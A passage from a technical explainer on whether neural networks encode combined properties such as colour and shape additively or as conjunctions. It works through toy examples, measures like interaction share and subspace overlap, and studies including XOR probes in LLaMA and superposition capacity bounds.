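| Red square | (5, 5, 4) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (5, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, 5, 2) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Network A is nearly factored. Its first unit depends only on colour and its second only on shape, but its third is more active for red squares and blue circles. Network B has one unit for each pair of colour and shape. A probe trained on all four objects identifies colour perfectly in both networks.

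*Interaction share.* Network A's overall average is (3, 3, 3). Red contributes (2, 0, 0), square contributes (0, 2, 0), and the interaction for a red square is (0, 0, 1). The squared lengths are 4, 4 and 1, so the interaction accounts for 1/9 of the variance, or 11%. In Network B the three squared lengths are equal, so the interaction accounts for 33%.

The *parallelism score* here is the cosine between the red-minus-blue difference for squares and the same difference for circles. In Network A, the differences are (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2), so the score is (16 − 4)/20 = 0.6. In Network B, they are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), so the score is 0.

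*Cross-condition generalisation.* A probe trained to separate red from blue on Network A's squares uses the direction (4, 0, 2). The red square scores 28 and the blue square 8, so the threshold is midway, at 18. The red circle scores 24 and the blue circle 12, so the probe classifies both correctly. In Network B, both circles score exactly at the threshold, so their scores don't distinguish red from blue.

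Network A passes the last test despite its interaction. Let *u* be the red part, *v* the square part and *r* the interaction for a red square. In any two-by-two grid, a probe trained on the squares classifies both circles correctly if

$$\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2 > 2\,\lvert v\cdot(u+r)\rvert$$

If the parts are perpendicular, the right-hand side is zero and the interaction only has to be smaller than the colour part. Good generalisation therefore doesn't prove that a code is factored.

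Bernardi and colleagues warn that a factored code can also fail if its colour and shape directions are not perpendicular. Suppose the colour direction is *u* = (1, 0) and the shape direction is *v* = (1, 1), with no interaction and an overall average of zero. The red and blue squares are at (2, 1) and (0, 1), so a probe trained on them has a threshold of 1 on the first coordinate. The red and blue circles are at (0, −1) and (−2, −1), so the probe classifies both as blue. The parallelism score is still 1, so using both measures can reveal this case.

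All three tests depend only on distances and angles. If Network A's interaction were twice as strong, its four objects would be equally far from one another, as they are in Network B. The tests would then give the same results for both networks, even though only one of them has a unit for colour.

### Measuring the interaction in a real network

A researcher can measure the interaction's share of the variance by averaging many activations for each pair, splitting the averages into their parts, and dividing the interaction's variance by the total. The share is 0 for a factored code and (*C* − 1)(*S* − 1)/(*CS* − 1) for a perpendicular conjunctive one, but noise in the averages also adds to the measured interaction variance.

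Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, estimated how much noise contributes to the interaction share. They gave ten language models documents that switched language every three sentences and topic every four. The two factors were the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic switch, with three values each. In artificial data whose true averages were exactly additive, realistic noise alone produced an average interaction share of 5.2%. With shuffled labels, the share was about 50%, which matches the formula for a three-by-three grid. A measured share has to be compared with both numbers.

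Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, remove the noise instead. They divide the recordings in half and estimate each interaction term twice. If the estimates are $r + e_1$ and $r + e_2$, their dot product is

$$(r+e_1)\cdot(r+e_2) = \lVert r\rVert^2 + r\cdot e_1 + r\cdot e_2 + e_1\cdot e_2$$

The errors are independent, so the last three terms average to zero.

A real interaction can still be a by-product of how networks compute. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word's form and grammatical class had purely additive effects on the scores for the next word. The networks with ReLUs had a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false positives. The interaction was tiny, with a median share of about 0.6% in the widest networks. Networks without a nonlinearity cannot produce an interaction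 from additive inputs.

The share of variance that an additive model explains also depends on which total variance is used. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) reports that an additive model explained only 32–48% of the variance in three language models' representations of texts with attributes such as sentiment and cuisine. The paper argues that the rest can't be interaction, because the dataset sampled the attributes independently. But independent sampling doesn't rule out interaction, since a network can give every colour-shape pair its own direction even if all the pairs are equally common. The unexplained variance could therefore include interaction, but it may also include differences between texts with the same attributes, which averaging over those texts would have removed.

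### Counting dimensions and comparing subspaces

Shai and colleagues count how many dimensions are needed to account for 95% of the variance in activations, starting with the directions in which activations vary most. For five colours and three shapes with perpendicular vectors, the count is 6 for a factored code and 14 for a conjunctive one.

The number of dimensions needed to explain most of the variance can be lower than a code's full number of dimensions. For Shai and colleagues' five three-state factors, 135 of the conjunctive code's 242 dimensions explain 95% of the variance, so the factored code's 10 dimensions should be compared with 135.

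A weak interaction can fit within the 5% of variance that the count leaves out, and a conjunctive code can have few dimensions, as Thorpe's dense code does. The count is also uninformative for very small grids. Two dimensions hold only 89% of the variance in Network A, so its count is three, the same as Network B's.

Shai and colleagues also use a "vary-one" analysis, which looks for the directions that belong to each factor. To find those for colour, they would keep the shape fixed, vary the colour, and subtract the average for that shape. This leaves

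$$h(c,s) - \text{average over colours} = u_c + r_{cs}$$

They would then pool these vectors across shapes and take the directions of greatest variance. Repeating the procedure for shape gives a second subspace, and the overlap between the two is

$$\frac{1}{d_{\min}}\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the closest matching directions. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other.

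| Five colours, three shapes, perpendicular vectors | Factored | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions when colour varies | 4 | 12 |
| Dimensions when shape varies | 2 | 10 |
| Dimensions of both together | 6 | 14 |
| Overlap | 0 | 0.8 |

In the conjunctive code, the two subspaces share the eight interaction dimensions, so their separate dimensions add up to 22 instead of 14.

If the dimensions of two subspaces add up to the dimension of the space they span together, the subspaces share no direction, but they may not be perpendicular. Shai and colleagues treat this result as a sign of perpendicular subspaces, yet two lines 60° apart also produce it, with an overlap of 0.25. Overlap does not prove that a code is conjunctive, since Zhang and Marin-Llobet found overlapping subspaces in a nearly additive code.

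The number of directions kept for each factor also affects the result. Keeping only the four strongest for colour and two for shape can discard a weak interaction and reduce the overlap to 0. The method needs inputs that differ in only one factor, which may not exist if the factors depend on each other. For those cases, Shai and colleagues fit a linear regression for each factor and compare the directions the regressions use, though they note that an accurate regression doesn't imply perpendicular subspaces.

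### Separable features and mixtures

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for whether a multi-dimensional feature breaks down into simpler ones. The feature is separable if its axes can be rotated so that the coordinates split into two statistically independent groups. It is a mixture if it consists of two features that are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

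Real activations rarely meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that *a* and *b* share under any rotation:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b)$$

The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that have nearly the same value along some direction. "Nearly" means within a tenth of the typical variation around that value.

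A factored code for coloured shapes is separable if colour and shape are independent and have perpendicular directions. One rotation then puts colour in four coordinates and shape in two, so *S* is 0. No rotation separates fifteen perpendicular pair vectors in this way. They form a mixture, because 14 of the 15 objects have the same value along the direction for "red square", which gives a mixture index of 93%. The index for the factored code is 80%, because 12 of the 15 objects have the same value along the direction for red.

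Both codes are reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition, so the separability index is what distinguishes them. But the index can be above 0 for a factored code if the factors are correlated or their directions are not perpendicular. In practice, Engels and colleagues group an SAE's latents by cosine similarity, reconstruct the activations from one group at a time, and examine the result two dimensions at a time. The test can therefore miss structure that needs more dimensions or that the SAE has divided between groups.

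### Changing one factor

Unlike these tests, an intervention can show which parts of an activation the network uses. To change a red square to blue, a researcher subtracts the activation for a red circle from the activation for a blue circle, adds the difference to the red square's activation, and runs the rest of the network. The output should then correspond to a blue square.

In Network A, this changes (5, 5, 4) to (1, 5, 6), while a real blue square produces (1, 5, 2). The colour and shape units are correct, so the edit works if later layers ignore the third unit. In Network B, the result is (1, −1, 0, 1). The unit for red squares is still on and the unit for blue squares is still off.

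The test has to measure the network's output, because a probe can detect a change that doesn't affect that output. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted activations from one timer value to another, a probe read the intended value in 94% of cases, compared with 7% for random shifts of the same size. But the one shift they tested on the models' predictions had no consistent effect beyond that of a shift in the other timer.

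Removing a factor is less informative than replacing it, because removal can cause selective damage even in a fully conjunctive code. Zhang and Marin-Llobet removed the directions that separate the averages for one timer, then trained new probes for both. This mainly damaged the probe for the timer they had removed. Network B, which is fully conjunctive, would pass the same test perfectly. Removing the direction that separates average red from average blue leaves the shape part and the interaction, so a linear probe can read shape but not colour.

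Researchers can also remove the interaction between properties. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used prompts that give the interval between two months and ask for the same interval from a third. They separated the last token's activation into parts for each month, each pair of months, and all three together, then subtracted one interaction at a time. Removing the interaction between the first two months reduced accuracy in the middle layers. Removing either of the other pairwise interactions made little difference, although both had clear structure. As a baseline, they removed everything except the overall average, because a model can use other tokens to recover some of the information that an intervention removes.

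Researchers can also measure the interaction share on behaviour. Ma and colleagues prove that if a researcher removes parts, such as "red" and "square" for coloured shapes, independently at random, the variance in behaviour that their separate effects can't explain is exactly the variance due to interactions. But later layers are nonlinear, so they can produce an interaction in behaviour from a factored code.

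### Correlations, frequencies and scaling

Suppose a unit is on only for red squares and blue circles. If all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, the unit is on for half of red objects and half of blue ones, so it has no colour part. But if 80% of red objects are squares while blue objects are evenly split, the unit is on for 80% of red objects and 50% of blue ones. A researcher who averages over the objects as they occur would then conclude that the unit represents colour.

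*Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) shows that correlated inputs made individual inputs appear to have direct effects on simulated responses that depended only on combinations of inputs. A model with interaction terms still predicted new data better than one without them, so comparing the two models' predictions can expose the error.

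Giving every pair equal weight removes this effect from the averages. The averages for rare pairs are still less precise, so each pair should also have the same number of examples. Probe accuracy should be reported separately for each pair, because a probe that always fails on a pair that makes up 1% of the inputs can still be 99% accurate overall.

Correlations in a network's training data, unlike those in the test set, can change the code itself. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) found higher parallelism scores in models trained on data whose attributes carried less information about each other. Balancing the test set would not and should not remove that difference.

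Many networks also rescale activations between layers, and dividing each vector by its length can create an interaction. For example, a code could represent the red square and circle as (3, 4) and (3, 0), and the blue ones as (−3, 4) and (−3, 0). This code is exactly factored. The squares have length 5 and the circles length 3, so after division the first coordinate for red is 0.6 for a square but 1 for a circle. The interaction now accounts for about 5% of the variance. Shai and colleagues measure activations before the final normalisation, but the next computation uses the normalised ones, so it matters whether a researcher reports measurements from before or after that step.

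Researchers sometimes rescale activations. Houghton and colleagues divide each dimension by its standard deviation, because a few dimensions of a transformer vary so much that they would otherwise dominate the results. Rescaling can't create an interaction in a factored code, but it can change the size of an existing one. In Network A, the standard deviations are 2, 2 and 1. Dividing by them raises the interaction's share from 11% to 33% and lowers the parallelism score from 0.6 to 0, the same values as for Network B.

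### Codes that change between layers

A network can have a factored code at one layer and a conjunctive one at the next, since a single ReLU can detect a pair such as "black circle". Houghton and colleagues found almost no interaction between words and grammatical classes at the input of six language models, but the interaction grew in later layers. Researchers therefore must run the tests at each layer, using the same token position.

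The position matters because each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied both of Bernardi and colleagues' measures to a text version of the monkeys' task. They took activations just before each new stimulus and just before the response. Lower layers represented the stimulus, while middle and higher layers better represented the hidden rule in a way that generalised.

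Interventions can show how the code at one layer depends on the code at another. In the months task, the interaction among all three months became important around layer 18. When Arora and colleagues removed the interaction between the first two months at layer 15, the three-way interaction did not form.

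## What trained networks have been found to do

Small transformers trained on artificial data give the clearest evidence that networks learn factored codes. Shai and colleagues generated their data from five hidden processes, each emitting one symbol at every step. Three of the processes have three possible symbols and the other two have four, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations. Each combination became a single token with an arbitrary number, so nothing about a token shows that it stands for five symbols.

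### Five processes in one stream of tokens

To predict the next token well, the network has to estimate the hidden state of every process from the tokens so far. As before, five separate estimates vary in 10 dimensions, while a joint estimate varies in 242.

The main network had four layers and 120-dimensional activations. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance. During training, this number quickly fell below what the factored code needs, then settled at 11. A joint code would have needed 135 dimensions, more than this network had. A network with 480 dimensions is therefore more informative, because it had room for the joint code and still learned the factored one. Training on longer sequences made little difference.

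A linear regression could recover all five estimates from the activations, but it could also do this with a joint code, so the vary-one analysis is more informative. By the end of training, the five processes' separate dimension counts added up to 14, while all the processes together took up 12 dimensions, which means they shared few directions. The total is above 10 because two of the processes spread over as many as four dimensions instead of two.

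The overlap between processes fell during training for all ten pairs, but only in the two strongest directions of each process. The weaker directions continued to overlap, but they hold little of the variance, so the code is nearly factored.

The factoring starts before the first layer. The network received one arbitrary token for each of the 432 combinations, which amounts to Thorpe's local code. A transformer first looks up a learned vector for each token, and in this network that step turned the arbitrary labels into sums of parts. After training, the 432 vectors varied in only about 12 dimensions. A factored code needs that many because each of the three factors with three symbols takes two dimensions and each of the two factors with four symbols takes three (3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12).

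The prediction task favours a code with a separate part for each of the five processes. When the processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A code with separate parts suits the last step of a transformer, which computes a score for each token as a weighted sum of the activations. These scores act as log-probabilities. A task whose answers depended on particular combinations might produce a different code, as it did in the macaques that learned which pairings of colour and shape led to a reward.

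The factored code doesn't require the processes to be independent. In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on the symbols that earlier ones emitted. The tokens reveal those symbols, so a network can still update its five estimates separately without losing information. The trained network again used about 10 dimensions.

### Factoring at a cost in prediction

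Shai and colleagues then made factoring lose information by replacing each token, with probability ε, by a random one. A token that would be very unlikely to come from the first process is more likely to be a random replacement, so it also gives less information about the other four processes. The estimates now depend on one another, and a factored code cannot represent that dependence.

The experiments used eight noise levels, from none to 50%. At every level, the network first compressed its activations to about 10 dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. With noise of up to 5%, it stayed close to this factored code. With more noise, it later expanded into further dimensions and its predictions improved. The information it gained in this later phase had been available from the start, so the factored code had been limiting its accuracy. Even at 50% noise, the final distribution of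 variance looked more like that of a factored code than a joint one.

Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring. Another possibility is that the networks first learn whatever most improves their predictions. Separate estimates of each process capture most of what can be predicted in this data, so such a network would learn a factored code before a joint one even if it had no bias towards factoring. Training on data in which combinations predict more than the individual processes do would distinguish the two explanations, but none of these experiments used such data.

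Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a summary forward, gave weaker results. A simple recurrent network with 32 units matched the transformers, needing 10 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance, but one with 64 units needed about 16. A network with 256 units had room for the joint code, but its variance was still distributed more like that of a factored code. LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, spread their variance over extra dimensions even at 32 units. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the architecture or the training process.

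### Agents that respond to each other

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, November 2026) changed the activations to see whether the network relies on the separate parts, which none of those earlier experiments did. It used processes that influence each other. Each simulated agent has a hidden memory, and each agent's output becomes the other's input. If the agents' memories start out uncorrelated and an observer sees everything they emit, the observer can keep a separate estimate for each agent without losing information.

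The transformers learned these separate estimates, and a linear readout explained at least 99.2% of their variance. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that held the estimate for one agent with the part from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what they should be under the new estimate. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. The edit did not work for some of the other processes they tried.

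The saving grows quickly with the number of agents. In a version of the game "telephone", where each agent passes its output to the next, a factored code has at most 8*N* dimensions for *N* agents and a joint code has up to 9^*N* − 1. For five agents these limits are 40 and 59,048, though 95% of the variance of the joint estimates fits into 124 dimensions. The networks needed about an eleventh as many dimensions as that. With three or more agents, the number they needed was always within one of the number for a factored code.

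Hiding part of the data made networks use more dimensions. When the observer cannot see what one agent emits, the estimates for the two agents become entangled, and in one set of examples this raised the number of dimensions required from 8 to about 22. Networks trained on the full data used 16 dimensions on average, twice as many as they needed, and those trained on the partial data used 27. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons.

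Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of interacting sequences can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, but this description saves dimensions only when the agents are simple. The same data may allow several such descriptions, and it is not yet known which one a transformer will learn. The experiments used small networks and known processes. Ehrlich and colleagues say the next step is to search for such parts in language models, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

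### Images of familiar things in new combinations

The longest line of evidence from models trained on natural data concerns CLIP. In 2023, Trager and colleagues approximated each of its vectors as a sum of one vector per attribute. The way CLIP classifies images is one reason to expect such sums. To decide whether a picture shows a cat, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vector for a caption such as "a photo of a cat". The comparison is a weighted sum, and the same caption has to work whatever else is in the picture.

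Training data cover only a small share of the possible combinations. For example, Uselis and colleagues note that photographs commonly show a cat sitting on a person but rarely a person sitting on a cat. They cite many studies, including their own 2025 work, in which otherwise strong networks often failed when tested on combinations that differed from those in training.

A 2026 proof shows that reliable generalisation requires a factored code when the readout learns from either of two kinds of training set. The first contains just over half of all combinations, chosen at random. The second contains a single starting combination plus one variation for each factor, which makes 11 combinations out of 1,024 for ten factors with two values each.

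The measurements on real image models only partly fit this. The best additive approximation left 40–60% of the variance unexplained, and interactions between factors could account for some or all of it. Within the additive part, each factor used few dimensions, and the directions for different factors were nearly perpendicular.

Models with more additive codes tend to be more accurate on unseen combinations, but this is a correlation across models, and better training could improve both. Showing that the additive part is responsible for the accuracy would require removing the interaction from one model's vectors and retesting that model.

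### XORs of unrelated properties

The best-known evidence for conjunctions in a language model came from an attempt to disprove their existence. XOR (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of two properties is present. For red or blue squares and circles, the XOR of "red" and "square" is true for red circles and blue squares, and false for red squares and blue circles. In a factored code, these pairs lie on opposite diagonals of a grid of color and shape, so no weighted sum can separate them. If a linear probe can compute an XOR from a representation, that representation therefore contains an interaction term.

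Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that language models might make the XOR of two properties readable even when the models have no obvious use for it. Experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) supported this, although Marks had thought the idea absurd and ran them to refute it.

Marks used statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar" and put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Each statement had three yes-or-no properties: whether it began with "Alice", contained "not", and was true. Marks recorded the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, at the final full stop and trained linear probes on them. The probe for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was almost perfectly accurate on statements it had not seen. Marks also tested random text that ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed",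 and a probe for the XOR of those two word choices was almost perfectly accurate on unseen text too.

The right baseline for an XOR probe is 75% accuracy, because a probe that detects "at least one of the two" is correct for three of the four combinations. Marks also shuffled the model's weights and repeated the test. Probes could still detect the individual words, but probes for their XOR did no better than the baseline. The interaction therefore depends on something the model learned in training.

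Others who tried it had mixed results. When one commenter tested a different model on product reviews, the XOR of the speaker and the sentiment reached at most 75%, although each property alone was above 90%. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, the XOR of another pair of properties exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. The term "arbitrary XORs" is therefore too broad for what has been found.

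### Why an XOR can be readable and still be small

Marks was puzzled because the XORs seemed to imply that probes should fail on new data. Suppose a probe learns to recognise true statements from examples that all begin with "Alice". In those examples, the XOR of "true" and "Alice" is the opposite of "true", so the probe will rely on both directions. When the statements begin with "Bob", the XOR matches "true" instead. If the two directions are equally strong, their contributions then cancel and the probe does no better than chance. Yet when Marks moved the truth probe from statements beginning with "Alice" to ones beginning with "Bob", it worked well.

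The puzzle disappears if the XOR is weaker than the properties themselves. Let truth shift the activations by 1 in either direction and let the XOR shift them by ½ in a perpendicular direction. The probe then weights the two directions by 1 and ½. On the familiar statements its score is

$$\pm(1 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12) = \pm 1.25$$

and on the new ones it is

$$\pm(1 \times 1 - \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12) = \pm 0.75.$$

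The sign is right in both cases. A second probe could still read the XOR perfectly if little else makes the activations vary in that direction. One reply to Marks made the same point about relative strength.

The data support this explanation. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third directions of greatest variance, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. So LLaMA's code for these properties looks mostly factored, with a small interaction that a probe can detect. But the probe for truth transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it, which suggests a larger interaction between truth and "not".

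A small interaction for every pair would also be less alarming than Marks feared. *N* properties have about 2^*N* XORs if each XOR can combine any number of properties, and a model that represented all of them would hold far more than anyone had assumed. Another reply proved that this is impossible for large *N*, because a layer needs roughly 2^(*N*/2) dimensions to make every such XOR readable. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 properties. The proof does not rule out representing every XOR of just two properties, since there are far fewer of these.

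### By-products of other computations

The replies offered several reasons why a model might produce XORs it does not use. One was interference. If the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, help carry two properties, each property may be represented slightly differently when the other is present. That difference is an interaction, and a probe can find it as long as it is consistent. Houghton and colleagues found that ReLU networks developed tiny interactions on purely additive tasks, which fits this account.

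Redundancy may also help explain why XORs are readable. A commenter passed random on/off inputs through ten random layers and found that XORs became readable only if the input contained many copies of each property. Another commenter suggested that early layers compute many combinations in advance because which ones later layers will use isn't yet determined. If so, the model never uses most of the XORs.

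Marks's probes can't distinguish between these explanations, because Marks only read the activations. Nobody in the discussion removed an XOR direction and checked whether the model's output changed. A clear interaction can be irrelevant to the output, as two of the three pairwise interactions were in the months task of Arora and colleagues. The third interaction is good evidence that a language model uses some interactions, but there is no such evidence for the XORs of "Alice" and "not".

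### Computing every pair with few neurons

A network that did need many conjunctions could compute them with relatively few neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task called Universal AND, in which a network receives *m* on/off features and must report for every pair whether both are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

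The construction shares neurons between pairs of features. Each neuron reads a small random subset of the features and becomes active if at least two of them are on. A readout detects whether two particular features are both on by averaging the neurons that read both. Other features may activate some of those neurons, but this barely changes the average if only a few features are on at once.

For very large *m*, the number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of log *m*. If the features themselves are in superposition, the number grows roughly as √*m* according to the theorem in the main text, or as *m*^(2/3) according to the abstract. These rates leave out logarithmic factors that matter in practice. In the construction, a neuron reads each feature with probability (log *m*)²/√*d*, where *d* is the number of neurons. For 1,000 features and natural logarithms, that probability is below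 1 only with more than about 2,300 neurons.

For Marks, a probe succeeds if the scores for the two classes fall on different sides of a threshold, however close to it. Hänni and colleagues set a stricter condition: the score must be within a small error of 1 when both features are on and of 0 otherwise. They prove that a later layer can easily use features that meet this condition but may be unable to combine features that are only separable by a threshold. The stricter condition also requires an interaction, since scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 break the equality of sums that holds in a factored code.

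They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights meets this condition without any training. Any wide network would then represent pairwise conjunctions as a by-product. Marks's shuffled model shows no sign of this, but both results can be correct. The theorem covers one layer with a few features on at a time, and it allows the signal to be too faint for a probe trained on 2,400 examples to find among everything else that varies in a language model.

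### What networks learn when pairs are the task

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs of inputs. The networks learned to solve the task, but not with the construction that Hänni and colleagues had shown to be possible. Every neuron was connected to every input with one of two weights, such as 0.1 or −0.25, assigned in no visible pattern.

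For any two inputs, the neurons then form four groups. Group A has the positive weight for both inputs, B₁ only for the first, B₂ only for the second, and C for neither. With a small constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU, and leaving out the effect of other inputs, the activations are:

| Inputs that are on | A | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
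| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so it computes AND. But the four columns are independent of one another, and other combinations give every other function of the two inputs. For XOR, one that works is

$$\tfrac{20}{3}\,(B_1 + B_2 - 2C).$$

A network trained only on ANDs therefore makes XORs readable as well. In *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, a post about the same experiments, Newgas offers this as a new answer to Marks's puzzle. The mechanism is plausible because a language model has many conjunctions worth computing, such as a first name "Michael" with a last name "Jordan". No one has tested whether LLaMA's XORs arise this way.

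The training also rewarded the networks for computing the AND of every pair of inputs, and it gave the rare cases with both inputs on as much total weight as the common cases. Language model training provides no such incentive. The conjunctions also depended on sparsity. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on at once, some networks output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, an additive approximation, instead of their AND. This was most common when there were no more neurons than inputs.

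### When the effects of latents add up

Conjunctions could also show up in behaviour, as effects that two latents have together but not separately. In removal experiments published in October 2026, Ma and colleagues measured such effects in language models trained on ordinary text. The latents' individual effects predicted most of the change in many cases, but some interaction remained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour.

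The size of the interaction depended on the task. In all three main models, effects were closer to additive for copying text and matching verbs to subjects than for recalling facts. Ma and colleagues also tested how well each method ranks subsets by their effect, by correlating the predicted order with the actual one. The correlation averaged 0.978 when the predictions used only individual effects and 0.996 when they also included interactions between pairs. Adding an equal number of randomly chosen three-way interactions instead helped less, so the improvement does not come merely from having more terms.

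Interactions were usually smaller in later layers. The same was true when Ma and colleagues replaced the latents with random mixtures of them, which suggests that part of the decrease is unrelated to the latents. Fewer layers remain after a later intervention, so there is less nonlinear computation to make the effects depend on one another. The effects of smaller changes were also closer to additive. Removing only half of each latent's contribution shrank the interaction in eight of nine cases. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so additive effects in a test with small changes are weak evidence about the code.

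Steering with latent directions gave much larger interactions. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the effect on a test of 1,400 exam questions. Individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the combinations rose from 0.59 to 0.78.

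Later layers can create interactions of their own, so these results do not show that the model stores conjunctions at the layer where the researchers intervened. A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well without its latents having additive effects. Across six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often using additive predictions to select latents produced a poor subset.

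## How the choice of code changes the number of features

Suppose a network represents objects that vary in six ways (colour, shape, size, texture, position and orientation), each with ten possible values. A factored code has 6 × 10 = 60 features, while a conjunctive code with a feature for every combination of six values has 10⁶ = 1,000,000.

A network that binds factors two at a time needs 1,500 features, 100 for each of the 15 pairs of factors, which falls between the counts for the factored and conjunctive codes. If partial descriptions of every length count, from "red" to a complete description, there are 11⁶ − 1 = 1,771,560 features, because each factor either takes one of its ten values or stays unspecified, and the empty description doesn't count. A seventh factor with ten values would add 10 features to the factored code and 9 million to the conjunctive one.

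### Composition and superposition compete for room

Olah explains the trade-off between composition and superposition by counting patterns. A layer of *m* on/off units has 2^*m* patterns, a number Olah calls the layer's volume. If *n* features can occur in any combination, each of the 2^*n* combinations needs its own pattern, so *n* can't exceed *m*. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, each feature needs just one pattern. Twenty units have 1,048,576 patterns, so they can represent either twenty features that combine freely or about a million that never occur together.

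The sixty properties in the example can't combine freely, because no object is both red and blue. If they could, there would be about 10¹⁸ combinations, but only a million occur. Olah describes the unused combinations as "holes" that a network can use to store other features in superposition. For example, four on/off units have sixteen patterns, which is enough for ten colours. A factored code that uses superposition within each factor therefore needs 24 units for all six factors, while a dense conjunctive code needs 20 units. The numbers are close because both codes must distinguish the same million objects, which takes at least log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits.

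### How many dimensions the features need

Real units take graded values, so counting on/off patterns gives only a rough idea of capacity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, derive limits for features that are directions. They consider *m* features, at most *k* of them active at once, and ask how many dimensions *d* a layer needs so that a decoder can recover the strength of every feature. The answer depends on the decoder:

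$$\text{nonlinear: } d \approx k\log\frac{m}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{linear: } \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k} \;\lesssim\; d \;\lesssim\; k^2\log m$$

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The nonlinear decoder has to search for the activations with the lowest L1 norm that would produce the observed vector. A linear decoder computes one weighted sum per feature, as a probe does.

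The factor *k*² comes from interference. Among *m* random directions in *d* dimensions, the largest overlaps are around √(log *m* / *d*). When *k* features are active, their overlaps with the direction being read can add up to *k* times that amount. Keeping the total below a fixed error therefore takes about *k*² log *m* dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement needs far fewer dimensions, even if the network stores a feature along one direction and reads it along another.

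Adding a constant to the weighted sum and applying a ReLU doesn't help much either. If the output is positive exactly when the feature is present, then the weighted sum is above some threshold in exactly those cases, so a linear probe could also detect the feature.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues work out an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical transformer layer has 4,096. These figures are rough because the calculation sets the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. The linear figure also covers the worst case, in which the overlaps of all 100 active features shift the reading in the same direction. For most sets of features the overlaps partly cancel, so if a linear reader is allowed to fail on unusual inputs, the number of dimensions it needs grows with *k*, the number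 of active features, instead of *k*².

### Capacity does not rule out conjunctions

Conjunctions greatly increase the number of features, but only one is active per object:

| One object, six factors of ten values | Factored | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Features, *m* | 60 | 1,000,000 |
| Active at once, *k* | 6 | 1 |
| *k* ln(*m*/*k*) | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| *k*² ln *m* | 147 | 13.8 |

With nonlinear decoding, the two codes need the same number of dimensions, because 6 ln 10 = ln 10⁶. This holds for any number of factors, provided they all have the same number of values.

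The linear formula's apparent advantage for conjunctions rests on two figures that are not realistic layer sizes. The 147 dimensions it gives for the factored code is too high, because 60 perpendicular directions fit in 60 dimensions without interfering. The figure of 13.8 for conjunctions is too low because it leaves out a constant. Garg and colleagues' random construction fits a million directions into about 220 dimensions and keeps every overlap below ½, so a threshold can pick out each direction. A layer with thousands of dimensions therefore has room for either code.

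But a conjunctive code this crowded makes individual properties hard to read. Red objects account for 100,000 of the million vectors. If the vectors point in random directions, a weighted sum can separate the red ones from the rest only in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The bounds guarantee that the network can read whatever the code treats as a feature, which here is each complete description, so they are of little use to a later layer that needs to respond to red.

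### The cost of learning each combination

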